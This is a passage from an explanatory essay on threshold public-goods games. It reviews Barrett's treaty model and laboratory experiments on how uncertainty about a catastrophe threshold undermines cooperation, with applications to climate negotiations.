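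When the loss is large, a treaty works by making any player who leaves it worse off. Barrett shows this with the game of six players who need 120 units, when p is 0.9. Under the treaty, each player contributes 20. If one leaves, the other five contribute a total of 84, which is 36 short. The deserter can contribute the missing 36 and keep 4, or contribute nothing and keep 4 on average. As a member, it would have kept 20. This works because the signatories can commit to their contributions before the deserter chooses. Barrett justifies this assumption by citing the rule in international law that treaties bind their members.

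In the middle region, the treaty can deter members from leaving only by threatening to let the catastrophe happen if one does. That threat generally isn't credible. In the example with 20 countries and a loss of 300, the remaining 19 would do better to raise their total from 570 units to about 574.5, just enough to make it worthwhile for the deserter to supply the rest. The deserter then supplies about 25.5 units instead of 30, so it gains by leaving. The best available treaty then has three members supplying three units each. With one unit from each of the other 17 countries, the total is 26, against a threshold of 600. Raising the threshold to 4,000 makes the threat credible, but only if the loss is between about 16,361 and 16,371, while the middle region runs from 16,200 to 19,800.

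Models that assume identical countries may make a full treaty look easier than it is. In *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions*, Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues (2020) studied unequal regions in two numerical models of the climate and the economy. In the simpler model, with a known threshold of 2.5 degrees of warming, eight of eleven regions were pivotal, meaning that if any one of the eight left, the remaining regions would stop keeping warming below the threshold. Six of these, including Europe, the United States and India, had reason to stay. China and the Middle East did not, since their cuts would cost them more than the damage they would avoid. If Russia or Japan left, the others would make up the shortfall, which gave both a reason to free ride. Payments between regions could hold the full coalition together in this model, but in the more detailed one the threshold did not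 make the coalition more stable.

### What changes when the threshold is uncertain

A known threshold deters free riding because a small shortfall brings on the whole loss. An uncertain threshold replaces this cliff with a slope, on which a small shortfall raises the expected loss only slightly. In Barrett's example, this hardly affects what the group should do, but greatly raises the loss needed to keep a single country from cutting back:

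| Threshold | Loss that makes ruling out catastrophe worthwhile for the group | Loss that keeps each country to its share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| 590–610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550–650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500–700 | 113 | 6,800 |
| 450–750 | 153 | 10,950 |

For the uncertain ranges, the figures in the last column come from applying Barrett's payoff formula to a country that cuts its contribution while the others keep to theirs. His article prints higher figures, starting at 8,703 for the range from 590 to 610, but these don't fit the formula. Even at a loss of 1,000, a country that cut its contribution from 30.5 to 30 units would save about 15 but add 25 to its expected loss, so it would not cut. The effect is in the direction he reports, but smaller.

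Doubt about how much restraint is needed still has a large effect. If each country would lose 500 in a catastrophe, a treaty can prevent it when the threshold is known to be 600 units, but not when the threshold may be up to 10 units higher or lower. In the uncertain case, the group has reason to supply 610 units instead of 600, but in equilibrium it supplies only 20. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine programmed to set off a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem, because countries would then know exactly where the threshold was.

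A range with equal odds is a favourable case, because it has a definite upper end. Countries can aim for that point and know they are safe. Most distributions tail off gradually, so there is no such point to coordinate on, and some risk remains even if a treaty succeeds.

Barrett finds that fat tails matter little here, even though they make very high thresholds more likely. Near the middle of the distribution, the probability that one more unit is decisive depends mostly on the distribution's spread.

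Suppose the threshold in his example follows a bell curve centred on 600, with a standard deviation of 50. A country's thirtieth unit costs it about 29 net and lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.8 percentage points, so the unit is worth supplying only if the country would lose at least about 3,600 in a catastrophe. With a much fatter-tailed curve of the same scale (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the required loss is about 3,900. If the standard deviation of the bell curve falls to 10, the required loss drops to about 730. Reducing the uncertainty therefore helps far more than thinning the tails, but even with the narrower curve, countries that stop at 600 face roughly even odds of catastrophe.

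Later treaty models reach similar results. When Emmerling and colleagues made the threshold uncertain, the scope for cooperation shrank significantly. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models warming that builds up over time and tipping that occurs at random. In that model, the threat of tipping strengthens free riding, raises emissions and reduces the number of countries in the coalition. The coalition shrinks again after tipping occurs.

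## What happened when groups faced an unknown threshold?

The model predicts that groups that know the threshold, or nearly know it, will contribute enough to be safe, and that groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds will contribute nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2012 on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played the chip game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, and the loss was either €15 or equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20.

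Each game had two stages. In the first, every player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of their own chips, but neither announcement was binding. In the second, after seeing all ten proposals and pledges, the players chose their actual contributions simultaneously and anonymously. They played five practice rounds, each time with different people, and then one round for money. The instructions did not mention climate change. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a volunteer determined it at the end by spinning a wheel on a computer screen.

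| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Mean proposal for the group | Mean total pledged | Mean total contributed | Lowest and highest totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 136–159 |
| The loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 152–161 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 55–107 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 44–120 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not detectably reduce success. The difference between eight and ten successes could easily be due to chance, and both failures happened because one player gave far less than they had pledged. When a group aims exactly at a known threshold, a single defector is enough to make it fail. Many players seem to have anticipated this, since about a third of those who knew the threshold said they chose their contribution mainly to make up for chips that others might fail to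 supply.

All 20 groups that faced an unknown threshold failed. Sixteen contributed 100 chips or fewer, which gave them no chance of success. The other four had chances of 7, 9, 14 and 20 percent, and each lost on the spin of the wheel. Luck made little difference to the result, since with these chances the 20 groups together would have had an average of only half a success.

When the experimenters asked players for their best guess of the threshold, the average answer was 151 in one version and 153 in the other, close to the true average of 150. Misjudging the odds therefore doesn't explain the failure, unlike in earlier experiments on shared resources, where people who were unsure how large a stock was tended to overestimate it and take too much. Attitudes to risk don't explain it either. About 60 percent of the students preferred a sure €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing, but they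 contributed no differently from the rest.

### Either side of the dividing line

In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg reported results for five thresholds. They chose two on the safe side of the dividing line of 15.8 chips and three beyond it. The groups with a threshold of 150 and those with a range of 100 to 200 were the same groups as in 2012, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence for the contrast between a known threshold and a very uncertain one. The new evidence came from 300 more students, who faced the three ranges in between.

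| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Mean total contributed | Lowest and highest totals | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 136–159 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain, 6 with a chance of 30–80% | 154 | 148–160 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 80–139 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 68–130 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 55–107 | 18% |

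The groups with a range of 145 to 155 did better than the figure of four in ten suggests. Given the chances of escape that the other six gained through their contributions, one would expect at least six of the ten to escape. They also had a harder task than the groups with a known threshold. Ten players can reach 150 chips by giving 15 each, but to reach 155, five have to give 15 and five 16, and they had only their pledges to help them settle who would give more.

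Widening the range by another ten chips, to 140 to 160, reduced contributions by 36 chips and left no group with any chance of success. The best of the ten groups contributed 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

This fits a dividing line at 15.8, but it would fit a line at 11 or 19 just as well, because the experiment had no ranges between 10 and 20 chips wide. The model also predicts that contributions drop to zero beyond the line and stay there, but they dropped only part of the way and kept falling as the range widened. The difference between the widest range and the two intermediate ones was statistically significant, although the model predicts no difference.

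### What the players used talk for

Economists call announcements that cost nothing and bind nobody "cheap talk". Such a promise can still be believable if the speaker would want to keep it once the others believed it. A pledge of 15 chips meets this condition when the threshold is known to be 150. It fails when the threshold is known only to lie between 100 and 200, because the player gains by keeping the costly chips whatever the others believe, and the others can work this out.

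The students' announcements reflected the difference. When they knew the threshold, 83 percent of them proposed exactly 150. Most said they had proposed what was best for the group and had used their pledge to tell the others honestly what they would do.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, average proposals rose to 166, but only 29 percent of players proposed 200, the total that would have been best for the group. Players most often said they chose their proposal to set a realistic target, and next most often to get the others to contribute. Two thirds also said they made their pledge to get the others to contribute. Thirty-two of the 100 players pledged all 20 of their chips, but only two players gave all 20. On average, players pledged 15.8 chips and gave 7.7.

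These groups failed because their members did not keep their pledges. If everyone had kept them, a typical group would have had a 58 percent chance of reaching the threshold when it lay between 100 and 200, a 63 percent chance when the range was 135 to 165, and a 55 percent chance when it was 140 to 160.

Players' reactions to low pledges also depended on how uncertain the threshold was. When the threshold was known to be 150 and the pledges fell short of it, players gave more than they had promised, and the lower the pledges, the more they added. When the range was 145 to 155, some players responded to low pledges by raising their contributions and others by cutting them. In the three wider ranges, players broke their promises regardless of how much the group had pledged.

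Trust also fell as the threshold became less certain. When the threshold was known, 2 percent of players did not trust the others at all to keep their pledges, compared with 41 percent when the range was widest. Players in every version gave similar answers about how far they trusted people in general, so the distrust seems to have come from the game itself. Feelings of betrayal were most common at the intermediate range of 140 to 160, where 30 percent of players felt strongly betrayed, compared with 10 percent when the threshold was known and 16 percent when the range was widest. Players facing the widest range had probably expected little of one another from the start.

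If unkept pledges are the trouble, exposing them to criticism might help. The Paris Agreement on climate change relies on this approach, since countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the idea on 195 students in groups of five. The threshold lay between 50 and 100 chips, and the loss was €20. This puts the dividing line at about 21 chips, far below the range's width of 50. Players first chose a group target, then made pledges, and then contributed in two steps. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. The grades did not affect payoffs.

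In every version, the average target was higher than the pledges, and the pledges were higher than the contributions. Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. Grading worked best when players knew they would receive grades at the very end. Contributions were then 19 percent higher than without grading, and the average probability of catastrophe was 62 percent instead of 84 percent. That comparison had only ten groups on each side, so the improvement may have been due to chance.

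All the groups that contributed a lot had pledged a lot, but some groups that pledged a lot contributed little. Graders who gave their grades right after the pledges rewarded generous ones, while those who graded after the first contributions considered only what people had given. At the end, when two players had given the same amount, the one who had promised more got the worse grade.

### When the odds are unknown too

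In all these games, players knew how likely each possible threshold was. The experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues removed that knowledge too, by having a student in another room decide how to distribute the balls. It involved 180 students in groups of six, with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account was below the threshold after the last round, all six lost 90 percent of what they had kept. Before the first and sixth rounds, players could propose a total for the group but made no individual pledges.

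Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Ten knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240, in steps of €20. The last ten knew the 13 amounts but not their odds. A group's actual fate depended on which ball came out of the bag, so Dannenberg and colleagues compared the groups by asking how many had contributed enough to meet a given threshold:

| | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
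|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total contributed | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest totals | €120–126 | €58–122 | €26–118 |
| Groups that reached €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Groups that reached €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups with known odds did better than the €120 row suggests. A catastrophe in this game destroys only the money players have kept, so when all 13 possible thresholds are equally likely, a group does best on average by contributing €100, even though this gives it only a 46 percent chance of success. The average group contributed almost exactly that amount, which would count as a failure at €120.

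Statistical tests confirm that both kinds of uncertainty lowered contributions. Contributions fell by a further €18 when players did not know the odds, but totals varied so much between groups that, with ten groups in each version, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Unknown odds may well reduce contributions more than known odds do, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

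The contrast between a known and an unknown threshold is better supported, because another team has reproduced it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran closely matching versions of the earlier experiment with new participants in Australia and let them make pledges. Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average, and nine in ten reached $120. Groups that knew only the range of possible thresholds and the odds contributed $101, and three in ten reached $120. The comparison is weakened because the experimenters ran all the known-threshold groups after the others instead of assigning people at random. In a larger experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, uncertainty lowered contributions when the average threshold was demanding but not when it was modest.

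### Early contributions

The game run by Dannenberg and colleagues lasted ten rounds, so players could judge one another by their actions as well as their words. When the threshold was uncertain, a group's first-round contributions predicted its later contributions much better than its opening proposals did. Among groups that did not know the odds, first-round contributions had a correlation of 0.78 with contributions over the other nine rounds, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for opening proposals was 0.24, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in so few groups. Among groups that knew the odds, the correlations were 0.72 for first-round contributions and 0.58 for proposals.

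In two of the groups that did not know the odds, a small early difference grew large. One group contributed €6 in the first round and reached a total of €26, the lowest in the experiment. The other contributed €14 in the first round and reached €118. The first group could easily have made up the €8 difference over the next nine rounds. Groups that knew the threshold but started slowly gave more later and still reached €120.

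An early contribution is better evidence of willingness than a proposal because it costs something. Early contributions also matter to people who will contribute only if others do. Dannenberg and colleagues asked players whether they had given less than planned because the others gave little. When the threshold was known, 3 percent said they had, compared with 25 percent when players knew only the odds of each possible threshold and 40 percent when they didn't know the odds either.

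*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), an earlier account of the same experiment, includes 20 more groups. In one version, the threshold was most likely to be €120, instead of every value being equally likely. The opening proposals in those groups predicted the final total very well, with a correlation of 0.88, but first-round contributions did not predict what followed. In another version, the participants made the most likely value less clear by each adding a ball of their choice without knowing what the others had chosen. The proposals then predicted nothing, and first-round contributions again predicted what followed. People seem to look to one another's early behaviour when they have no obvious target. Of the 40 groups that faced any kind of uncertainty, only one collected as much as its members had proposed at the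 start.

Groups that shared the cost unevenly also collected much less in total, except where the threshold was known or its probability distribution had a clear peak. In the first round, 31 of the 50 groups contributed at least €12, or €2 per player on average. Eleven of these 31 groups had one player who gave nothing, and none had two.

These results don't prove that a good start causes success, because the experimenters did not control who started generously. A group that happens to contain generous people will give more in the first round and in every later one. The players' own accounts suggest that other players' example had some influence. The grading experiment has the same pattern and weakness. In the 11 groups that gave at least 75 of their 100 chips, players contributed an average of 12.6 chips each at the first step. In the six groups that gave 50 or fewer, they contributed 5.8.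 Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as someone who gave five chips or fewer at that step. Only one of the 11 successful groups contained a free rider, while the unsuccessful groups had between one and two on average.

### Why contributions did not fall to zero

The model correctly predicted that groups beyond the dividing line would fail to avoid catastrophe, but it wrongly predicted that their members would give nothing. Even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, only 30 percent of players gave nothing, while 36 percent gave exactly ten chips, the number of cheap ones they had. Giving all ten cost a player 50 cents after the return on them and earned the other nine players a total of €4.50. A third of the players explained their contribution as a compromise between their own interest and the group's, or simply as a use for cheap chips.

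In laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma, people typically give about half of what full cooperation would require. The groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment gave nearly three quarters of that full amount when the threshold was between 140 and 160 chips. The most common contribution, made by a third of the players, was 16 chips, a full share of the 160 needed for complete safety. These players acted as if they were still in a coordination game, but too many of the others did not.

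A group could not reach any of the ranges with cheap chips alone. No group facing a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165 reached even the lowest possible threshold, so none of the costly chips bought in those 20 groups helped prevent the catastrophe.

Partial cooperation achieved more in the game with €40 each than in the chip game. Dannenberg and colleagues calculated that selfish players who were indifferent to risk and knew the odds would contribute at most €40 as a group. Real groups gave an average of €101. Caution may explain some of the difference, since selfish players who dislike risk enough could sustain a total of €100. The possible thresholds in this game started at zero, so each extra €20 raised the chance of success by about eight percentage points, and the average group had a nearly even chance. The chip players who stopped at 77 had no chance of success, because their possible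 thresholds started at 100.

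## When does uncertainty leave cooperation intact?

How much threshold uncertainty hurts cooperation depends on the game. Cooperation collapsed most clearly in the chip game, but groups in several other experiments kept contributing when they faced a wide range of possible thresholds. Even so, *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) concludes from the literature that threshold uncertainty usually hurts cooperation, whereas doubt about the size or timing of the loss can sometimes help.

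### Joining or staying out

McBride ran an experiment to test his prediction that more uncertainty about how many participants are needed raises participation when success is worth a lot and lowers it when success is worth little. Most earlier experiments had found that this uncertainty lowers contributions, but none had varied the value of success.

McBride's players were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each of about 30 rounds, a computer sorted them into new groups of five and gave each of them one token to keep or spend. They could not talk. If enough members spent their tokens, everyone in the group earned a prize, worth 3 tokens in some sessions and 6 in others. Before choosing, each student estimated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or four of the others would spend, and earned more for accurate estimates. He used these estimates to calculate how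 likely each student thought they were to be pivotal.

According to the theory, a student should join only if that chance is at least one in three when the prize is 3 tokens, or one in six when it is 6. The table compares the predictions with average participation from the eighth round onwards, when players had had time to learn:

| Prize | Threshold | Predicted number joining | Average number joining |
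|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 3 tokens | 1 to 5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 6 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3.43 |
| 6 tokens | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3.45 |
| 6 tokens | 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.56 |

The averages moved slightly in the predicted directions. The fall at the lower prize comes from a single session with 25 students, and the evidence for the rise at the higher prize is even weaker. McBride considers the sessions in which the range changed halfway through the better test, because the same people faced both conditions. Four high-prize sessions switched between a known threshold and the widest range, and in three of them fewer students joined under the wide range. His significance tests also treat every choice as a separate observation, although the same students chose repeatedly, so they overstate how reliable the differences are.

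This is weak evidence that uncertainty helps cooperation, but better evidence that cooperation can survive it, since participation fell by only 14 percent where the theory predicted that nobody would join.

Uncertainty about the threshold probably still made the groups less likely to succeed. When the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each joiner adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, so the averages in the table imply success rates of 46 percent at the lower prize and 71 percent at the higher one. With a known threshold of three, the rates would have been about 56 and 82 percent, assuming that students chose independently. Uncertainty therefore lowered the success rate by roughly ten percentage points at both prizes, even though at one of them slightly more students joined under uncertainty.

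The widest range also gives a simple test of the decision rule, because a student's chance of being pivotal is one in five whatever the others do. Under the rule, everybody should join for a prize of 6 and nobody for a prize of 3, but 70 percent joined for the larger prize and 50 percent for the smaller. Across the whole experiment, 65 percent of choices fitted the rule, compared with about half expected from random choice.

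Students became more likely to join as their chance of being pivotal rose, but only gradually. Just under half joined when that chance was furthest below what the rule required, and about three quarters joined when it was far above. McBride thinks this may explain the three sessions where the results were the opposite of the prediction. With a known threshold of three, a student who expects exactly two others to join is almost certain to be pivotal, while under the widest range of thresholds the chance is always one in five. Both chances may be high enough to justify joining, but people who respond to the size of the chance will join more often when the threshold is known.

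*Cooperative choice and its framing effect under threshold uncertainty* (Kotani, Tanaka and Managi, 2014) found that people in a similar game cooperated most when uncertainty was moderate, whether the group was trying to provide something good or prevent something bad.

### A hidden danger compared with no danger

When players in the chip game didn't know the threshold, they contributed about half as much as when they did. To test whether an uncertain danger motivates people more than no danger, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, had another 100 students play the game without a catastrophe. The best total for the group is then 100 chips, but a selfish player should contribute nothing, just as when the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200.

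Groups contributed an average of 77 chips when there was a catastrophe at an unknown threshold, compared with 49 when there was no catastrophe. The danger raised contributions by more than half, although the theory predicts no difference. In each game, 36 percent of players gave exactly ten chips. But 42 percent gave nothing when there was no danger, compared with 30 percent when there was, and a quarter of the players facing the danger gave up at least one costly chip.

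Barrett and Dannenberg infer that warnings of "dangerous" climate change have probably led countries to cut emissions somewhat more than they otherwise would have. The warnings are unlikely to prevent the danger, since every group that faced the hidden threshold still failed. These groups supplied 39 percent of the total that would have been best for them, compared with 49 percent for groups that faced no danger.

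The extra chips had some value only because every chip also paid a small return. If restraint below the threshold achieves nothing, a warning that produces this much extra effort only increases what people lose when they fail.

### Lower targets and cheaper effort

In a 2001 experiment that McBride cites, Suleiman and two colleagues found that the effect of uncertainty about the threshold depended on its average value. When the average was low, players gave more as the range of possible thresholds widened. When it was high, they gave less, though that fall could have been due to chance. A model in which people pay a fair share of what the group needs fitted the choices better than one in which each person maximises their own expected gain. This may explain the pattern, because people can still afford a fair share of a safe total when the average is low. Consistent with this, uncertainty did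 not reduce contributions towards a modest target in the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues.

In a larger test with repeated contributions, 378 students at Colorado State University played in groups of six. Each started with $40 and could give up to $4 in each of ten steps. They could see what the others gave but could not talk. In one version, the group needed to give $120, and if it fell short, there was a 50 percent chance that everyone would lose all they had left. In another, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $120, and if the group fell short, everyone was certain to lose what they had left.

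With the uncertain threshold, selfish, risk-neutral players would have given about $36 in total. Real groups gave $94, compared with $113 when the threshold was known. Their average contribution implies a 78 percent chance of keeping their money, almost the same as the 80 percent chance with the known threshold. The 80 percent combines the 60 percent of attempts that succeeded with an even chance for the rest.

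This comparison is biased in favor of uncertainty because the known threshold was at the top of the uncertain range instead of in the middle. The average amount needed was therefore only half as high in the uncertain game. In the chip game, by contrast, the average stayed at 150 throughout.

A third version set a known target of $120 and made the probability of loss fall steadily from 100% at $0 to 0% at $120. For any set of contributions, players had the same expected payoffs as with the uncertain threshold. Yet they gave $110 instead of $94, and reached $120 in 9 of 36 attempts, compared with none of 30 under the uncertain threshold. Part of the harm from an unknown threshold therefore seems to come from having no number to aim at, rather than from the incentive to free ride.

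The experimenters also repeated all three versions with unequal wealth, giving half of each group $50 and the other half $30. On average, these groups gave as much as the groups with equal wealth, and slightly more of them reached the target when it was known. Earlier experiments with known thresholds had found that unequal wealth either made success less likely or had no clear effect.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the chip-game results. In this experiment from Vienna, groups of ten students played nearly the same game, with the same known threshold of 150 and the same uncertain ranges of 140 to 160 and 100 to 200. Six of ten groups succeeded when the threshold was known. The average success probability was 74 percent with the narrower range and 50 percent with the wider one, and neither result differed significantly from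 the known threshold. In the original experiment, no group facing the narrower range had any chance of success.

The result for the narrower range is less surprising than it looks because a costly token in Vienna cost €0.50 instead of €1, which moves the dividing line from 15.8 to 15/0.45, or about 33. A range 20 tokens wide was therefore on the safe side of the line in Vienna but beyond it in Magdeburg. A range of 100 was far beyond the line in both cities, yet the Vienna groups still gave about as much as when they knew the threshold.

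They did so because they largely kept their word. The Vienna students pledged about as much as the Magdeburg students, but their contributions did not differ significantly from their pledges. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that practice rounds may have mattered, though they doubt that such a minor change should matter so much. The Magdeburg students had played five practice rounds and could see promises being broken, while the Vienna students had played none. The lower price is at least as plausible an explanation, since keeping a promise to give all 20 tokens cost €6 in Vienna and €11 in Magdeburg, but the experiments can't separate the two.

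Cooperation also collapsed in Vienna in a version where every member had to reach the threshold individually. Economists call this a weakest-link game, because the lowest contribution determines the outcome. When everyone knew that 15 tokens each were needed, nine of ten groups succeeded. When the requirement was anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens each, the average chance of success was 15 percent, and four in ten groups had no chance. Five percent of players gave nothing, and one such player is enough to make a group of ten fail. In theory, uncertainty should do less damage in this game, because each player's contribution is decisive as long as the others give enough.

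### What separates collapse from survival

The table compares the widest ranges in the games where contributions are added together. Some of the success rates are estimates from average contributions.

| Game | Possible thresholds | Contributions compared with a known threshold | Chance of escape with a known threshold | Chance of escape with an uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, prize of 3 | 1 to 5 joiners | 14% lower | 56% | 46% |
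| Los Angeles, prize of 6 | 1 to 5 joiners | 4% higher | 82% | 71% |
| Colorado, equal wealth | $0 to $120 | 17% lower | 80% | 78% |
| Vienna | 100 to 200 tokens | About the same | 60% | 50% |
| Magdeburg | 100 to 200 chips | 49% lower | 80% | 1% |

Magdeburg had the widest range relative to the stakes, more than six times as wide as the dividing line allows, compared with three times in Vienna. Los Angeles had five possible thresholds, which exceeded the limit of three for the small prize but not the limit of six for the large one. *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000) reviewed earlier experiments and likewise found that people give more when the return from reaching a threshold is high relative to its cost. These games differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor matters, but theory and experiment both give the strongest support to a high return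 for each party.

The lower end of the range also matters. In Los Angeles and Colorado, it was at or near zero, so even partial cooperation gave a group a fair chance of escape. If the Colorado groups had given only 39 percent of the maximum, as the Magdeburg groups did, they would still have had a 39 percent chance.

Communication helps groups cooperate, but it doesn't remove the harm from uncertainty. After playing without proposals or pledges, the Vienna students played again with them, and their success rate rose from 30 to 60 percent with a known threshold and from 37 to 50 percent with the widest range. The Colorado groups could not talk, and in the first of their three games they gave $19 less under uncertainty. The groups that Dannenberg and colleagues studied could make proposals, yet they gave €20 less. Both sets of groups played over ten steps, though with different ranges.

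Repetition can build trust or damage it. A player who sees others contribute step by step has some evidence that they can be trusted. But if the Magdeburg practice rounds taught students to ignore pledges, repetition damaged trust before the real game began. The Los Angeles students played many rounds, but their groups changed every time, so they could not build reputations and repetition had neither effect.

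### From students to states

The amounts that students give in a laboratory are a poor guide to what governments will do. The difference in giving between known and unknown thresholds is more likely to carry over, but several features of these experiments could make it larger or smaller.

The laboratory groups had five to ten members, far fewer than the nearly 200 countries in climate negotiations. Larger groups usually coordinate less well, and Carlsson and colleagues cite evidence that talking helps them less. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how well countries would cooperate on treaties that need almost every country. The group size is about right for a danger that only a few powers can create.

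Experiments with equal players also overstate how well states would cooperate, since unequal states cannot simply settle on equal shares. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite six studies in which people who valued a shared good differently reached the best outcome less often. The Colorado result is only partly reassuring, because those players differed in wealth but faced the same danger, while states also disagree about how bad the danger is and how much they would lose through restraint. Inequality could still help if one state has enough at stake and enough influence to act alone.

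The effect of the small sums is harder to judge. In theory, multiplying every cost and benefit by a billion changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. But much of the cooperation beyond the dividing line came from generosity, and it is easier to be generous with 50 cents than with a large part of a national economy. A government that answers to its own citizens may also be less generous. On the other hand, a danger to national survival might produce more caution than a loss of €15. In Magdeburg, though, students who disliked risk gave no more than the others, so there is little laboratory evidence that caution increases giving.

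Students may also calculate less carefully than governments with expert advisers. In Los Angeles, half the students joined even when the prize was too small to justify it, and 30 percent stayed out when it was large enough. More calculating players would have stayed out in the first case and joined in the second. Governments that behaved more like the theory would therefore cooperate more under narrow doubt and less under wide doubt.

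Some laboratory patterns also appear outside universities. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports repeated games in 134 Honduran villages, without an uncertain threshold. Groups settled into lasting patterns of high or low giving, which their early contributions predicted well. A village had about an even chance of settling into high giving when 60 percent of players began by giving more than 5.75 lempiras. So a good start probably matters for groups other than students, but villagers playing for small sums are very different from governments.

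Rivalry is a more serious omission. In these games, a player who keeps a chip gains money but no power over anyone else. A state that holds back a military or economic technology may fall behind a rival that doesn't, which adds to the cost of restraint. In the five-state example, a pause costs 2 and safety is worth 10, so joint restraint can hold with up to five equally likely thresholds. If losing ground to rivals costs each pausing state another 2, it can hold with no more than two. Rivalry therefore makes collapse more likely than the experiments suggest.

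These experiments may, however, understate how well states can cooperate, because players chose anonymously and could not fine or exclude anyone. States deal with one another for decades, can often see who has broken a promise, and can respond with trade restrictions or by withdrawing their own cooperation. McBride suggests that groups facing an uncertain threshold may need to punish or exclude those who don't take part. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that for climate negotiators, agreeing on the collective target matters less than finding a way to enforce it. But states may not use the tools they have. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they neither got the United States to join nor kept Canada from leaving.

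Finally, the experimenters in most of these games told players that the catastrophe was real, how much they would lose from it and how likely each threshold was. Governments have no comparable source for the odds, and some may doubt that there is a threshold at all. A government that thinks there is a one in five chance that the danger is real will value safety at only a fifth of the loss, which brings the dividing line five times closer.

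## Can better information restore cooperation?

If cooperation fails because the range of possible thresholds is too wide, narrowing the range should restore it. In theory, the range only has to shrink past the dividing line below which full cooperation is an equilibrium. But players in the chip game knew from the start how wide their range was, whereas scientists usually learn about a danger gradually. By the time they can say roughly where a threshold lies, the parties may have got used to doing too little.

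### A warning halfway through

Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in their Australian experiment. Players in groups of six had $40 each and could contribute over ten rounds. In two versions, the threshold initially lay somewhere between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, an unexpected on-screen message narrowed this range by 70 percent in one version, to between $84 and $156, and by 90 percent in the other, to between $108 and $132. The players then made new proposals and pledges.

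| Range in the second half | Mean total contributed | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120, known throughout | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0–240, no warning | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The milder warning had no clear effect. The sharper one made contributions jump in the sixth round, and they were significantly higher over the second half than without a warning. Seven of the ten groups reached $120, compared with three of ten without a warning. But $120 doesn't make a group safe when the threshold may be as high as $132. Allowing for this, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 42 to 61 percent. With only ten groups in each version, either improvement could be due to chance. There is good evidence that a precise warning raises contributions, but weaker evidence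 that it prevents catastrophe.

Groups that received the milder warning gave slightly more than unwarned groups but were slightly less likely to meet the threshold, because the warning ruled out low thresholds that a small total could have met. A total of $101 has a 42 percent chance of being enough when the threshold may be anything from $0 to $240, but only a 24 percent chance when it lies between $84 and $156. A narrower range therefore helps only if contributions rise enough to make up for this difference.

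Even after the sharper warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Only two in ten reached $132, which would have required $2 more from each player than $120, split equally. If everyone gives $20, each player has an equal chance of keeping the remaining $20 or losing 90 percent of it, which is worth $11 on average. If everyone gives $22, each player keeps $18 for certain.

### When the threshold turns out to be higher

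In this experiment, the warning narrowed the range around the same average. A real warning might also show that the danger is closer than people thought. In a follow-up with 750 people recruited online, Hurlstone and colleagues randomly assigned 25 groups of five to each of six versions. Each player had 40 tokens, worth 50 pence apiece, and there were again ten rounds. In two versions, the range moved up and narrowed halfway through.

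| What the groups knew | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 100 | All | – |
| 50–150 | 80% | – |
| Threshold of 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | All | 36% |

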